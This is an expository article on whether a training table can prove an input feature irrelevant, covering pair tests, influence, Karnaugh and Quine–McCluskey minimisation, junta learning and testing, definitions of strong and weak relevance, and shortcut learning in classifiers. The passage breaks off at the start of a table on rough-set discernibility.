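# When training data can show that an input feature is irrelevant, and what classifiers do when it cannot

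## Training tables, target functions and irrelevant features

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples that already carry the right answer. A hospital may have thousands of old chest X-rays, each marked "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The program, or learner, uses these to produce a classifier, a rule that gives an answer for new X-rays as well as old ones. Only some of what an X-ray shows bears on the answer. A metal marker that one hospital lays on its films, for example, has no effect on the patient's lungs. Statisticians, learning theorists and people who build classifiers have studied, in different ways, whether the examples alone can show that such a detail is irrelevant, and what classifiers do when they cannot.

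### The table and the function behind it

In a table of training examples, each row is one example. The last column holds its label (the answer), and every other column holds a feature, which is a recorded property of the example. John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, describe the learner's task as using labelled rows to produce a structure, such as a decision tree or a neural network, that predicts the label of a new row. To keep the arithmetic simple, every feature and label here is 0 or 1.

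The target function is the rule that gives the intended label for every combination of feature values, including those not in the training table. People choose the target, and their choice cannot always be inferred from the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey of the field, illustrates this with bird photographs that a classifier has to sort into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. Given the same photographs, someone who wants the birds sorted by their own characteristics regards the background as irrelevant, while someone who wants them sorted by habitat regards it as the feature to use.

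Most of the difficulties appear even in a target function with only three features, x1, x2 and x3. The label y is x1 XOR x2, which is 1 when x1 and x2 differ and 0 when they agree. The feature x3 has no effect on y.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

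This table is complete because it contains every possible combination of feature values, each with its label. Three features give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rows, and each further feature doubles the number, so thirty features need just over a billion. Real tables are far from complete. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, describe datasets of gene activity that usually cover fewer than 100 patients, with between 6,000 and 60,000 genes. Even if each gene were simply on or off, a complete table for 6,000 genes would need 2^6000 rows, a number with more than 1,800 digits.

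A missing row is a combination of feature values that could occur but is absent from the training table. A completion of the table is a function that agrees with every row present and assigns a label to each missing row. An example in the textbook chapter *Supervised Machine Learning* (artint.info) has five yes-or-no features, and so 32 possible rows, but only five training examples. At least 27 rows are missing, and each could have either label, so at least 2^27 functions, about 134 million, fit the training examples. To choose among them, the learner needs an inductive bias, which is a preference for some functions over others that does not come from the table.

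### Irrelevance as a property of the target

A feature is irrelevant if changing it alone, with everything else held still, never changes the value of the target function. As a formula, write x for a row of feature values and x^(i) for the same row with feature i flipped. Feature i is irrelevant to the target function f when

f(x) = f(x^(i)) for every x.

*Linear read-once and related Boolean functions* (2018) gives an equivalent definition, in which a function f does not depend on a feature if fixing that feature at 1 and fixing it at 0 leave the same function of the remaining features.

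In the eight-row table, checking whether x3 is irrelevant takes four comparisons. The rows 000 and 001 (features in order) both have label 0, 010 and 011 both have 1, 100 and 101 both have 1, and 110 and 111 both have 0, so x3 is irrelevant. A single comparison shows that x1 is relevant, because 000 has label 0 and 100 has label 1. *Learning symmetric k-juntas in time n^{o(k)}* (Kolountzakis, Markakis and Mehta, 2005) defines a feature as relevant if there are two inputs that differ only in that feature and have different labels. One such pair is enough to prove that a feature is relevant, but proving that it is irrelevant, with no further assumptions, requires checking all 2^(n−1) pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature, where n is the number of features.

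Kolountzakis and colleagues study juntas, which are functions of many features that depend on only a few. A k-junta depends on at most k features, so the running example is a 2-junta. Juntas are hard to learn because the learner must identify which features are relevant.

### When data can settle the question

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when it has the same value for every function or distribution compatible with the data and their assumptions. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) defines this generally enough to cover tables like this one.

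Here the candidates are the 256 possible functions of three binary features, and the quantity is whether the target depends on x3. The complete table leaves one candidate, which does not depend on x3. If the training table holds only the rows 000, 011, 101 and 110, with labels 0, 1, 1 and 0, the four missing rows can be completed in sixteen ways. One completion is x1 XOR x2, for which x3 is irrelevant, and another is y = x3, for which x3 is the only relevant feature, so whether the target depends on x3 is no longer identifiable.

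More data of the same kind would not help, because even ten thousand copies of those four rows leave the same sixteen completions. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, who coined the word "identifiability" in 1949, wanted to distinguish such limits from the problems of small samples, and Basse and Bojinov quote him on problems that persist "even from an infinite number of observations". An assumption can narrow the completions to one, but which one remains depends on the assumption. If we assume the target depends on exactly two of the three features, only x1 XOR x2 remains, while if we assume it depends on as few features as possible, only y = x3 does.

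### Dependence, association and use

A feature can "matter" in at least three senses. The target function may depend on it. It may be associated with the label in a particular set of rows, so that knowing its value improves a guess at the label. Or a particular trained model may use it, so that changing its value changes the model's output. None of these guarantees another.

When each row of the complete table is equally common, x1 alone does not help predict the label. Two of the four rows where x1 is 0 have label 1, as do two of the four where x1 is 1. Yet the label depends on x1 in every row, because changing x1 while keeping the other features fixed changes the label. Once x2 is known, x1 determines the label exactly. Analysts commonly score each feature on its own and discard the low scorers before training. Guyon and Elisseeff warn against this shortcut using a scatter of points arranged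 in the XOR pattern. On XOR data, it discards both of the features that determine the label.

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) distinguishes unconditional association, where a feature helps predict the label by itself, from conditional association, where it helps predict the label once certain other features are known. Neither implies the other. In the four-row table, x3 is unconditionally associated with the label because it matches the label in every row, but it adds nothing once x1 and x2 are known.

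This causes problems for definitions of relevance based on association. John and colleagues collected four definitions from the literature and applied them to an XOR problem with five features, in which X4 is always the opposite of X2, X5 is always the opposite of X3, and the label is X1 XOR X2. Under a definition based only on association with the label, none of the five features was relevant. Under one that also counted association with the other features, all five were. Under the remaining two, only X1 was relevant, because X2 and X4 can replace each other. John and colleagues responded by distinguishing strong from weak relevance. The flip test shows which features are relevant when the target is known, but the data here cannot identify the target, because only eight of the 32 combinations occur, and X1 XOR X2 and X1 XOR (not X4) give the same labels on all eight.

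To test whether a trained classifier uses a feature, we can apply the flip test to the classifier instead of the target, since both are functions from rows to labels. Suppose that, after training on the four-row table, model A outputs x1 XOR x2 and model B outputs x3. Both get all four training rows right.

| Feature | Target depends on it | Associated with the label by itself (four-row table) | Used by model A | Used by model B |
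|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| x2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| x3 | no | yes, perfectly | no | yes |

On the missing rows, where x3 is always the opposite of the label, model A is always right and model B is always wrong. A test set drawn from the same four combinations as the training table would never show this difference.

Large models have too many possible flips to check, so practitioners use importance scores instead. For example, they shuffle a column and record how much worse the predictions become. Such a score measures how much a model relies on a feature under one particular kind of change to the data. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents a software package for computing these scores, cautions that they are not equivalent to a general measure of statistical dependence. A low score for x1 can therefore describe model B correctly without being evidence that the target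 does not depend on x1.

### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

A core feature is one on which the target function depends. A spurious feature is irrelevant to the target function but associated with the label in the training data. This definition of a spurious feature is common, though *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has not agreed on a single one. A shortcut is a trained model's use of a spurious feature to predict the label. In the four-row table, x1 and x2 are core, x3 is spurious, and model B's use of x3 is a shortcut. In the complete table, x3 is still irrelevant but is not spurious, because it has no association with the label.

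The standard everyday example is a classifier that finds cows in photographs. Most photographs of cows have grass in them, so the classifier can do well by finding grass. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) shows an image-recognition system's output for a cow in a pasture, which includes "Cow" with a confidence of 0.99, along with "Pasture" and "Grass". For cattle on a beach, the listed labels include "Mammal", "Water" and "Beach", but not "Cow". The animal's shape is a core feature here, and the grass is a spurious one. Strictly, an image table has one column for each pixel, and "grass" is a pattern spread over thousands of them. Researchers who study such cases usually treat the background as a single column, often by having someone annotate it, and the definitions then apply.

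In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to classify images of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. This position rule is an XOR of left or right with top or bottom. The network easily classified new images that followed the same rule, but guessed randomly when shape and position were no longer correlated. It had learned to use position, whereas people would have used shape. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the network could not have inferred this difference from its training data, which is the same problem as in the four-row table.

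Shortcuts can arise even when no rows are missing. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse almost exactly the running example. The label is the XOR of two features, a third feature (x3) matches the label in most rows, and many further features are coin flips. All eight combinations of the first three features can occur, four of them rarely. They prove that when those four are rare enough, a two-layer network trained in the ordinary way approaches perfect accuracy on the common combinations and zero accuracy on the rare ones as the number of features grows. The network in effect becomes model B, even though the same amount of data would have been enough, or very nearly enough, to learn XOR if x3 had not been associated with the label. The proof requires the share of rare rows to shrink towards zero. For a fixed share,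 they have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns XOR but also keeps x3.

Dependence, association and use need different kinds of evidence. Proofs can establish what a table implies about the target, and how many rows, how much computation or how many separate data sources a learner needs to find the relevant features. These results hold only under the proofs' stated assumptions. Audits of datasets measure association and trace its source. Training experiments, observation of classifiers in use and trials of remedies provide evidence about what models use. That evidence is strongest when the experimenter wrote the target function and so knows which features are irrelevant.

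## Proofs about complete tables

With n binary features, a complete table holds 2^(n−1) pairs of partner rows, which differ only in feature i. The pair test compares the two labels in each pair. One disagreement proves that feature i is relevant, but proving it irrelevant requires agreement in every pair.

In the running example each feature has four pairs:

| Feature | Pairs of rows and their labels | Pairs that disagree | Verdict |
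|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 000/100: 0, 1; 001/101: 0, 1; 010/110: 1, 0; 011/111: 1, 0 | 4 of 4 | relevant |
| x2 | 000/010: 0, 1; 001/011: 0, 1; 100/110: 1, 0; 101/111: 1, 0 | 4 of 4 | relevant |
| x3 | 000/001: 0, 0; 010/011: 1, 1; 100/101: 1, 1; 110/111: 0, 0 | 0 of 4 | irrelevant |

A feature can be relevant even if the labels match in almost every pair of rows that differ only in that feature. One example is a target with twenty features whose label is 1 only on the row where all twenty are 1. For each feature, the labels match in 524,287 of the 524,288 pairs, and only the remaining pair shows that the feature is relevant. A proof that feature i is irrelevant therefore needs every pair for that feature, and since every row belongs to one of those pairs, it uses the whole table.

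In a complete table, an analyst can delete together all the features that pass the test. If two rows differ only in such features, the analyst can turn one row into the other by changing those features one at a time. Each change leads to another row of the table and leaves the label as it was, so the two rows have the same label. This argument needs the intermediate rows to be in the table, and most of them are missing in the five-feature problem of John and colleagues, where X4 is always the opposite of X2. In that problem, an analyst can delete either X2 or X4 without losing any information about the label, but not both.

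### Influence

The pair test treats a feature that matters in one pair the same as a feature that matters in all of them. Influence separates the two cases. It is the probability that flipping feature i changes the label of a random row:

Inf_i(f) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ f(x^(i)) ].

When all rows are equally likely, the influence of feature i is the number of rows whose label changes when feature i flips, divided by 2^n (El-Wazan, Younes and Doma, 2017, *A Quantum Algorithm for Testing Junta Variables and Learning Boolean Functions*). In the running example, x1 and x2 each have influence 8/8 = 1, and x3 has influence 0/8 = 0. In the twenty-feature example, each feature has influence 2/2^20, or about two in a million.

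Under this uniform weighting, a feature is irrelevant if and only if its influence is zero, as Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026) note in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*. An irrelevant feature has no disagreeing pairs, so its influence is zero. A relevant feature has at least one disagreeing pair, which contains two of the 2^n rows, so its influence is at least 2/2^n. The equivalence can fail with other weightings. Suppose the label is x1 AND x2, and x2 is 0 in every row that ever occurs. Flipping x1 then never changes the label of a row that occurs, so x1 has zero influence even though the target depends on it.

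Influence can also be computed without counting pairs. If we replace 0 with +1 and 1 with −1, in both the features and the label, XOR becomes multiplication, and the running example becomes y = x1·x2. Any binary function can then be written as a sum of products of features, each with its own Fourier coefficient. The influence of feature i is the sum of the squares of the coefficients on products that contain x_i. *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures* (2020) restates this well-known identity. In the running example, the only nonzero coefficient is 1, on x1·x2, which again gives influences of 1, 1 and 0. For x1 AND x2, the sum is ½ + ½x1 + ½x2 − ½x1·x2, so x1 has influence ¼ + ¼ = ½. Counting pairs gives the same result, because flipping x1 changes x1 AND x2 only in the half of the rows where x2 is true.

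If a feature is irrelevant, every product containing it has a coefficient of zero. Kolountzakis and colleagues therefore use a single nonzero coefficient to prove that every feature in its product is relevant. The coefficient on x1 alone measures how strongly x1 by itself is associated with the label. In XOR, x1 influences the label only through its product with x2, so this coefficient is zero and analysts who score features one at a time discard x1.

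### Logic minimisation

Circuit designers had a practical reason to remove irrelevant features long before machine learning researchers did, because a smaller formula needs fewer gates. Maurice Karnaugh published his map in 1953, and Willard Quine and Edward McCluskey developed their tabular method between 1952 and 1956. Both methods start from a complete table and look for a short formula made of AND terms joined by OR.

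The running example has label 1 on the rows 010, 011, 100 and 101. Written out in full, its formula has four terms with three features each. The Quine–McCluskey method merges two terms that differ in a single position and puts a dash there:

- 010 and 011 merge into 01–
- 100 and 101 merge into 10–

The terms 01– and 10– differ in two positions, so merging stops. The result is (NOT x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND NOT x2), which is x1 XOR x2, and x3 has gone. A Karnaugh map does the same thing by eye. It arranges the rows in a grid where neighbouring cells differ in only one feature:

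| | x2x3 = 00 | 01 | 11 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The designer circles blocks of neighbouring 1s. Each of the two blocks here contains both values of x3, so x3 drops out of both terms.

With a complete table this always happens. The method keeps only prime implicants, which are terms that guarantee label 1 and stop doing so if the designer removes any feature from them. Suppose a term guarantees label 1 and contains an irrelevant feature. Removing that feature adds only rows that are partners of rows the term already covered, and partners have the same label. The shorter term therefore still guarantees label 1, and the longer one was not prime. In the other direction, a formula without x_i gives the same output for both rows of every pair, so no correct formula can leave out a relevant feature. The features in the minimised formula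 are exactly the relevant ones. (Designers may also leave some rows unspecified, as "don't-care" rows, and then this guarantee no longer holds.)

Finding the shortest formula can require a lot of computation, because a function of 32 features can have more than 534 trillion prime implicants. Designers of large circuits therefore use heuristic programs such as Espresso, which usually find a short formula but do not guarantee the shortest. In the largest experiments that Ghoukasian and Kratsios ran, even Espresso failed to finish within three hours when given all the features. Their method estimates each feature's influence, gives Espresso only a few of the most influential features at a time, and repeats this on the errors that remain.

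### What a complete table assumes

A feature can be proved irrelevant from a table only if the set of possible values is finite and known, the table contains every possible row, each row fully determines its label, and no unrecorded variable affects the label.

Without row 111, the pair 110/111 in the running example has only one label, 0. If the missing label is 1, x3 is relevant, and the other seven rows don't rule that out. The proof that x3 is irrelevant also fails if x3 can take a value that isn't in the table. If x3 records a drug dose and a later patient receives a dose of 2, the eight rows don't cover the whole domain. The label could be x1 XOR x2 for doses 0 and 1 and always 1 for dose 2. Proofs of relevance still hold in both cases, because no missing row can change the labels of a pair that already disagrees.

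Random labels are worse because they undermine both verdicts. Suppose the label is always 0 when x1 and x2 are equal. When they differ, it is 1 with probability 0.9 if x3 is 0 and 0.6 if x3 is 1. Someone who records one case for each combination has a 29% chance of getting the running example's table, (0.9 × 0.6)² for the two pairs where x1 and x2 differ, and x3 then passes the pair test even though it affects the label. Noise can also make a pair disagree when the feature has no effect.

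An unrecorded variable can also make a relevant feature look irrelevant, or an irrelevant one look relevant. Suppose x3 records which of two scanners took an image, and an unrecorded variable, x4, is whether the patient came in as an emergency. If the scanner affects the label only for emergencies, and the table contains none, x3 passes the test on all four pairs but affects the label when emergencies appear later. If instead the emergency itself affects the label, and emergencies always went to the second scanner, pairs that differ only in x3 among the recorded features will have different labels, even though changing the scanner alone would not change the label. No test on the three recorded columns can detect either problem, so ruling them out requires knowing how the data came about.

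### The cost of collecting every row

Suppose rows arrive at random, with all N combinations equally likely. When j combinations are still missing, the next row is new with probability j/N, so the wait for a new one is N/j draws on average. Adding up the waits gives the coupon-collector formula, which Berend and Sher (2025) state in *On a Conjecture on Uniform Group Drawings in the Coupon Collector Problem*:

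expected draws = N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N).

For the eight-row table the waits are 1, 1.14, 1.33, 1.6, 2, 2.67, 4 and 8 draws, which add up to 21.7. The last missing row accounts for more than a third of the total.

| Binary features | Possible rows | Expected random draws to see them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | about 22 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 7,700 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 15 million |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | about 23 billion |

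These figures are the best case. Berend and Sher report that Boneh and Hofri proved the expected number of draws is smallest when all combinations are equally likely. Uneven frequencies can raise it a great deal. If one of the eight combinations turns up once in a thousand draws, seeing it takes a thousand draws on average, while seeing all eight takes an average of 22 when they are equally likely.

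### When the learner can choose the rows

Some learners can make membership queries, choosing any combination of feature values and receiving its label, instead of waiting for rows to arrive. A chemist who mixes chosen ingredients to see whether they react is making membership queries. Queries let the learner avoid repeated rows, so it can collect the complete table in 2^n steps. Without further assumptions, it still needs all 2^n rows to prove a feature irrelevant, because it must check every pair of rows that differ only in that feature.

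An assumption about the number of relevant features changes this. *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries* (Bshouty and Costa, 2017) studies targets with at most d relevant features among n. Exact learning means identifying the whole function, with no error on any row. The paper shows that a learner that makes no random choices has to query a universal set, in which every choice of d features shows all 2^d combinations of values. Otherwise, if every query returns 0 and some combination of values for d features never appears, the target could be constant, with no relevant features, or it could be 1 on exactly that combination, with d relevant features. The size of the smallest universal set is at least proportional to 2^d log n.

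The four-row table of the previous section (000, 011, 101, 110) is a universal set for d = 2, because any two of its columns contain 00, 01, 10 and 11. A universal set may not be enough by itself. In this table, y = x1 XOR x2 and y = x3 both fit the labels, and both depend on at most two features. Damaschke proved, in work that Bshouty and Costa build on, that a universal set followed by a number of well-chosen queries proportional to d log n is always sufficient.

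The extra queries can find a relevant feature by halving. Given two rows with different labels, the next query is for a new row, made by changing half of the differing features in one row to match the other. The new row's label must differ from that of one of the original two, and the new row and that row differ in about half as many features. Repeating this gives two rows that have different labels and differ in a single feature, which is a disagreeing pair in the pair test. To find another relevant feature, the halving starts again from two rows in the universal set that have different labels but agree on every relevant feature found so far. If there are no such rows, the list of relevant features is complete. A further relevant feature would mean that two combinations of values agree on the features already found but have different labels, and the universal set contains both combinations.

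In the four-row table, 000 (label 0) and 011 (label 1) differ in x2 and x3. The learner can then query 001. If its label is 0, comparing it with 011 proves that x2 is relevant, and comparing it with 101 (label 1) proves that x1 is. The assumption allows at most two relevant features, so five rows are enough to prove that x3 is irrelevant, instead of all eight. If the label of 001 is 1, the target is x3.

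The reduction in queries grows quickly with n. A learner can build a universal set by flipping coins, and the probability of failure after m random rows is at most C(n, d) × 2^d × (1 − 1/2^d)^m, where C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose d features from n. Bshouty and Costa reproduce the standard argument for this bound. For 1,000 features, of which at most three are relevant, 180 rows bring the bound below 5%. Halving takes at most ten queries for each relevant feature, so about 210 queries identify the target, whereas the complete table has 2^1000 rows. These results depend on the limit of three relevant features. If the target has a fourth, the learner may declare it irrelevant.

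Junta testing is a way to check that assumption. A tester for k-juntas makes queries and outputs "accept" or "reject". Bshouty and Haddad (2026), in *Classes Testable with $O(1/\epsilon)$ Queries for $\epsilon$ Below an $n$-Independent Threshold*, give the usual requirement. If the target is a k-junta, meaning that it depends on at most k features, the tester must accept with probability at least 2/3. If the target differs from every k-junta on at least a fraction ε of all rows, the tester must reject with probability at least 2/3. Repeating the test and taking the majority answer makes either error arbitrarily rare. If the target is not a k-junta but differs from one on less than a fraction ε of rows, the tester may give either answer.

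The number of queries does not depend on n. *Testing Juntas and Junta Subclasses with Relative Error* (Chen, Pires and colleagues, 2025) gives the best general result as O(k log k + k/ε) queries, where O(·) leaves out constant factors, and notes that some multiple of k log k is unavoidable. Bshouty and Haddad reach O(k2^k + 1/ε), which is better when ε is very small because 1/ε is not multiplied by k.

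Testers avoid the dependence on n by grouping features. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues randomly divides the features into a number of blocks proportional to k², enough to make it likely that no two relevant features share a block. It then halves over blocks instead of single features. If changing a block alters the label, that block must contain a relevant feature, so if the algorithm finds more than k such blocks, the target cannot be a k-junta and the algorithm rejects. Because the algorithm does not identify the relevant feature within a block, acceptance is evidence that few features matter but does not show which ones are irrelevant.

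Membership queries are often impossible in practice. An investigator cannot choose a combination of 6,000 gene activities and then obtain a patient who has it to diagnose. A trained classifier is much easier to query because it returns an output for any row an investigator enters. The same methods then show which features the classifier's output depends on.

### Checking a sample of pairs

When there are too many pairs to compare, an investigator who can make queries can still compare some of them. Draw a row uniformly at random, flip feature i, and see whether the two labels agree. If the influence of feature i is p, one such comparison agrees with probability 1 − p, and m independent comparisons all agree with probability

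(1 − p)^m ≤ e^(−pm).

The chance that all m pairs agree, (1 − p)^m, is at most δ whenever the influence p is at least ln(1/δ)/m. So if all m pairs agree, the investigator can conclude with confidence 1 − δ that the influence is below ln(1/δ)/m. For 95% confidence, ln(1/0.05) is about 3.0, so 300 pairs give a bound of about 1%. If the influence were exactly 1%, the chance of 300 agreements would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%.

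The bound does not depend on the number of features, so 300 pairs give the same bound for a feature whether there are ten features or a million. Setting δ to 0.05/1,000 gives 95% confidence that the bounds for 1,000 features all hold, but it raises the number of pairs needed for a 1% bound from about 300 to about 990 per feature.

A feature whose influence is below 1% may still be relevant. With twenty features, changing it could still change the label on as many as 10,000 of the million or so rows. In the earlier example, where only one row has label 1, testing 300 random pairs would detect a given feature's relevance less than once in a thousand attempts. The bound also applies only to influence over uniformly random rows. If the rows that matter in practice come from some other distribution, the investigator should draw the starting rows from that distribution, so that the bound applies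 to influence under it.

Without queries, the table must already contain pairs of rows that differ only in the feature being tested. Ghoukasian and Kratsios estimate influence from such pairs. These pairs are scarce when the table is small compared with the domain. With thirty binary features, 1,000 random rows contain about 0.0005 such pairs in expectation, and it takes roughly 800,000 rows to raise the expected number to 300.

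### A classifier with no error on a complete table

If a classifier labels every row of a complete table correctly, it computes the same function as the target on those rows, regardless of how it was trained. Its predicted label therefore cannot change when an irrelevant feature flips, and it cannot be using a shortcut to choose its labels.

A classifier that makes few errors over the complete table can make little use of an irrelevant feature as a shortcut. Suppose a classifier h is wrong on a fraction e of all rows, and feature i is irrelevant to the target. Whenever flipping feature i changes the output of h, h must be wrong on at least one of the two rows, because both have the same correct label. The influence of feature i on h is therefore at most 2e. If h has 1% error, for example, flipping feature i changes its output on at most 2% of rows. Model B from the previous section, which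 outputs x3, reaches this limit because it is wrong on half of the eight rows and x3 has influence 1 on its output. Its perfect score on the four training rows does not bound the influence of x3, because e counts errors over all eight rows.

The guarantee covers only the labels. Most classifiers compute a score between 0 and 1 and output label 1 when the score exceeds 0.5. Suppose the score is 0.75 + 0.2·x3 when x1 and x2 differ, and 0.05 + 0.2·x3 when they agree. All eight labels are correct, but the score changes by 0.2 when x3 flips. If a hospital later acts only on cases with scores above 0.9, x3 determines which of the cases with label 1 it acts on.

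The table also doesn't determine a classifier's output between the listed values. A neural network trained on x3 = 0 and x3 = 1 will accept x3 = 0.5, just as a network trained only on black and white pixels will accept a grey one. Adding the term 4·x3·(1 − x3) to a score leaves it unchanged at 0 and 1 but raises it by 1 at 0.5. A classifier with that term can make no errors on the complete table and still output label 1 for every input with x3 = 0.5.

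## Proofs about tables with missing rows

A missing row can have either label, so a table with m missing rows has 2^m completions. The four-row table from the opening section (000, 011, 101 and 110, with labels 0, 1, 1 and 0) is missing the other four rows, so it has 2^4 = 16 completions.

The pair test divides the sixteen completions by which features they ignore. Each of the four pairs of rows that differ only in x3 now has one row present and one missing. A completion that ignores x3 must give each missing row the same label as its partner. This fixes all four missing labels, so x1 XOR x2 is the only completion that ignores x3. By the same reasoning, y = x3 is the only completion that ignores x1 and the only one that ignores x2. The other fourteen completions depend on all three features.

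The argument works for any table. Suppose that no pair for feature i disagrees, and that q of its pairs are incomplete, with one or both rows missing. Half of the ways to fill in an incomplete pair make its two labels agree, so

share of completions that ignore feature i = 1/2^q.

This share is never zero, so without a disagreeing pair nobody can prove from the table alone that feature i is relevant. It equals 1 only when q is 0, so even one incomplete pair prevents a proof of irrelevance.

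Restoring the row 001, with its label 0, proves x1 and x2 relevant, as the previous section showed, and so rules out y = x3. Three rows are still missing, each from a different pair for x3, so only one of the eight possible completions ignores x3. The other seven, including y = x3 AND (x1 OR x2), depend on it. The previous section's limit of two relevant features would rule out those seven, but the five rows alone do not.

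The one-in-eight figure comes from counting functions and is not the probability that x3 is irrelevant. If all completions are treated as equally likely, each missing label is a fair coin flip, and the rows in the table carry no information about the missing ones. A learner that predicts missing labels better than chance does so because its inductive bias suits the target.

### Four definitions of relevance

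If the table cannot identify the target, one option is to define relevance by which rows occur and how often. Three of the four definitions that John and colleagues compared do this. Here X_i is the feature, Y is the label, S is all the other features together, and lower-case letters are particular values. Under each of the last three definitions, X_i is relevant if the inequality holds for at least one combination of values.

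| Definition | X_i is relevant if | Relevant in Correlated XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | it appears in every Boolean formula for the target | X1 |
| 2 | p(Y=y given X_i=x) ≠ p(Y=y) | none |
| 3 | p(Y=y, S=s given X_i=x) ≠ p(Y=y, S=s) | all five |
| 4 | p(Y=y given X_i=x, S=s) ≠ p(Y=y given S=s) | X1 |

Correlated XOR is the five-feature problem from the opening section, where the label is X1 XOR X2, X4 is always NOT X2, and X5 is always NOT X3. Eight of the 32 combinations occur, all equally often.

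Under definition 2, no feature is relevant, because half of the matching rows have label 1 whatever value a single feature has. Definition 3 is too broad and counts even X3 as relevant, although X3 reveals only the value of X5. This happens because each of the eight rows has probability 1/8 before X3 is known, and learning that X3 is 0 rules out four of them and doubles the probability of the rest. Under definition 4, a feature is relevant if it adds information about the label once all the others are known. Under definition 1, it is relevant if every correct formula needs it. X2 and X4 meet neither definition, because each can replace the other. An analyst who deleted every feature that is irrelevant under definition 4 would therefore keep only X1, which by itself predicts the label no better than chance.

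John and colleagues concede that exact opposites are unlikely in practice, but point out that a common encoding has the same effect. A colour with four possible values is usually encoded for a neural network as four columns, exactly one of which is 1. Only four of the sixteen combinations can occur, and any three columns determine the fourth, so all four would be irrelevant under most of the definitions.

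Their solution has two degrees of relevance. A feature is strongly relevant if it satisfies definition 4. It is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but adds information about the label once some smaller set S′ of the other features is known:

p(Y=y given X_i=x, S′=s′) ≠ p(Y=y given S′=s′).

The set S′ may be empty. In Correlated XOR, X1 is strongly relevant. X2 and X4 are weakly relevant, because both labels are equally likely when only X1 is known, and adding either feature determines the label. No choice of S′ makes X3 or X5 informative, so both are irrelevant. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, restated the idea using the Bayes classifier, which always predicts the most probable label given the true distribution. Removing a strongly relevant feature makes the Bayes classifier worse. Removing a weakly relevant one does not, but adding it to some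 smaller set of features improves the classifier.

Whether a feature is strongly or weakly relevant depends on which other columns are in the table. Turney gives the simplest case in *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features*. Adding an exact copy of a strongly relevant feature to the table makes both the original and the copy weakly relevant, even though the target has not changed.

Whether a feature is irrelevant also depends on which rows occur. The 24 absent rows of Correlated XOR allow 2^24 completions, about 16.8 million, all of which depend on X1. For each of the other four features, exactly 256 completions ignore it, so the pair test does not distinguish X3 from X2. John and colleagues can call X3 irrelevant "in the strongest possible sense" because they wrote the target themselves and their definitions cover only rows with positive probability. If the 24 absent rows are impossible,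 as with the four colour columns, ignoring them does not affect the conclusion. If they are possible but absent from the data, X3 could matter on one of them.

Weak relevance therefore does not separate core features from spurious ones. In the four-row table, all three features are weakly relevant when the rows are equally common. Turney calls a feature primary if it helps by itself and contextual if it helps only in combination with other features. The spurious feature is the primary one in this table.

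Strong relevance is more reliable. When the label has no noise, a binary feature is strongly relevant under definition 4 exactly when there are two occurring rows that differ only in that feature and have different labels. These rows are a disagreeing pair, so the feature is relevant to the target whatever the missing labels are.

### Smallest sufficient sets

Another response to missing rows is to look for the smallest sufficient set of features. A set is sufficient if no two rows in the table have the same values for all of its features but different labels. The missing rows can then be filled in so that the label depends on those features alone. Researchers in at least four fields have searched for such sets, often for different purposes.

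Circuit designers meet incomplete tables when some inputs can never reach the circuit. They mark those rows "don't care" and give them whichever labels make the formula shortest. The four-row table looks like this as a Karnaugh map, with a dash for each missing row:

| | x2x3 = 00 | 01 | 11 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | 0 | – | 1 | – |
| x1 = 1 | – | 1 | – | 0 |

A designer may circle dashes together with 1s, so the two middle columns form a single block. Its four cells share only x3 = 1, so the minimised formula is y = x3. Ghoukasian and Kratsios explain that the program Espresso uses don't-care rows in the same way. If the other four inputs never arrive, this is a good circuit because a wire replaces several gates.

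Crama, Hammer and Ibaraki (1988), in *Cause-Effect Relationships and Partially Defined Boolean Functions*, applied the designers' mathematics to a problem where the missing rows do matter. They describe the labels of those rows as "unknown, but relevant", and more observations could reveal them. Their example is a patient who records for a week which of eight foods he ate each day and whether he had a headache. Seven of the 256 possible diets have a label, which leaves 2^249 ways to complete the table. The doctor wants a short list of foods that could explain why he had headaches on some days and not others.

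For every pairing of a day with a headache and a day without, a sufficient set of foods, which Crama and colleagues call a supporting set, must contain at least one food that the patient ate on only one of the two days. Three days with headaches and four without give twelve such requirements. Eight sets meet all twelve and would fail at least one if any food were removed. The two smallest are foods 5 and 8, and foods 6 and 7. For either pair, the patient had a headache on exactly the days when they ate both foods or neither. The two pairs have no food in common, so the record does not prove that any particular food matters.

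Rough set theory, which Zdzisław Pawlak founded as a way to reason with incomplete descriptions of objects, has the same construction under other names. A reduct is a sufficient set from which no feature can go without two rows coming into conflict. (Pawlak's theory has several kinds of reduct, and this is the kind defined relative to the label.) The core is the set of features that belong to every reduct. Skowron and Rauszer showed how to compute reducts from a discernibility matrix, which lists the features on which each two rows differ. For the four-row table, the comparisons between rows with different labels are:

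| Rows compared | Features that differ |
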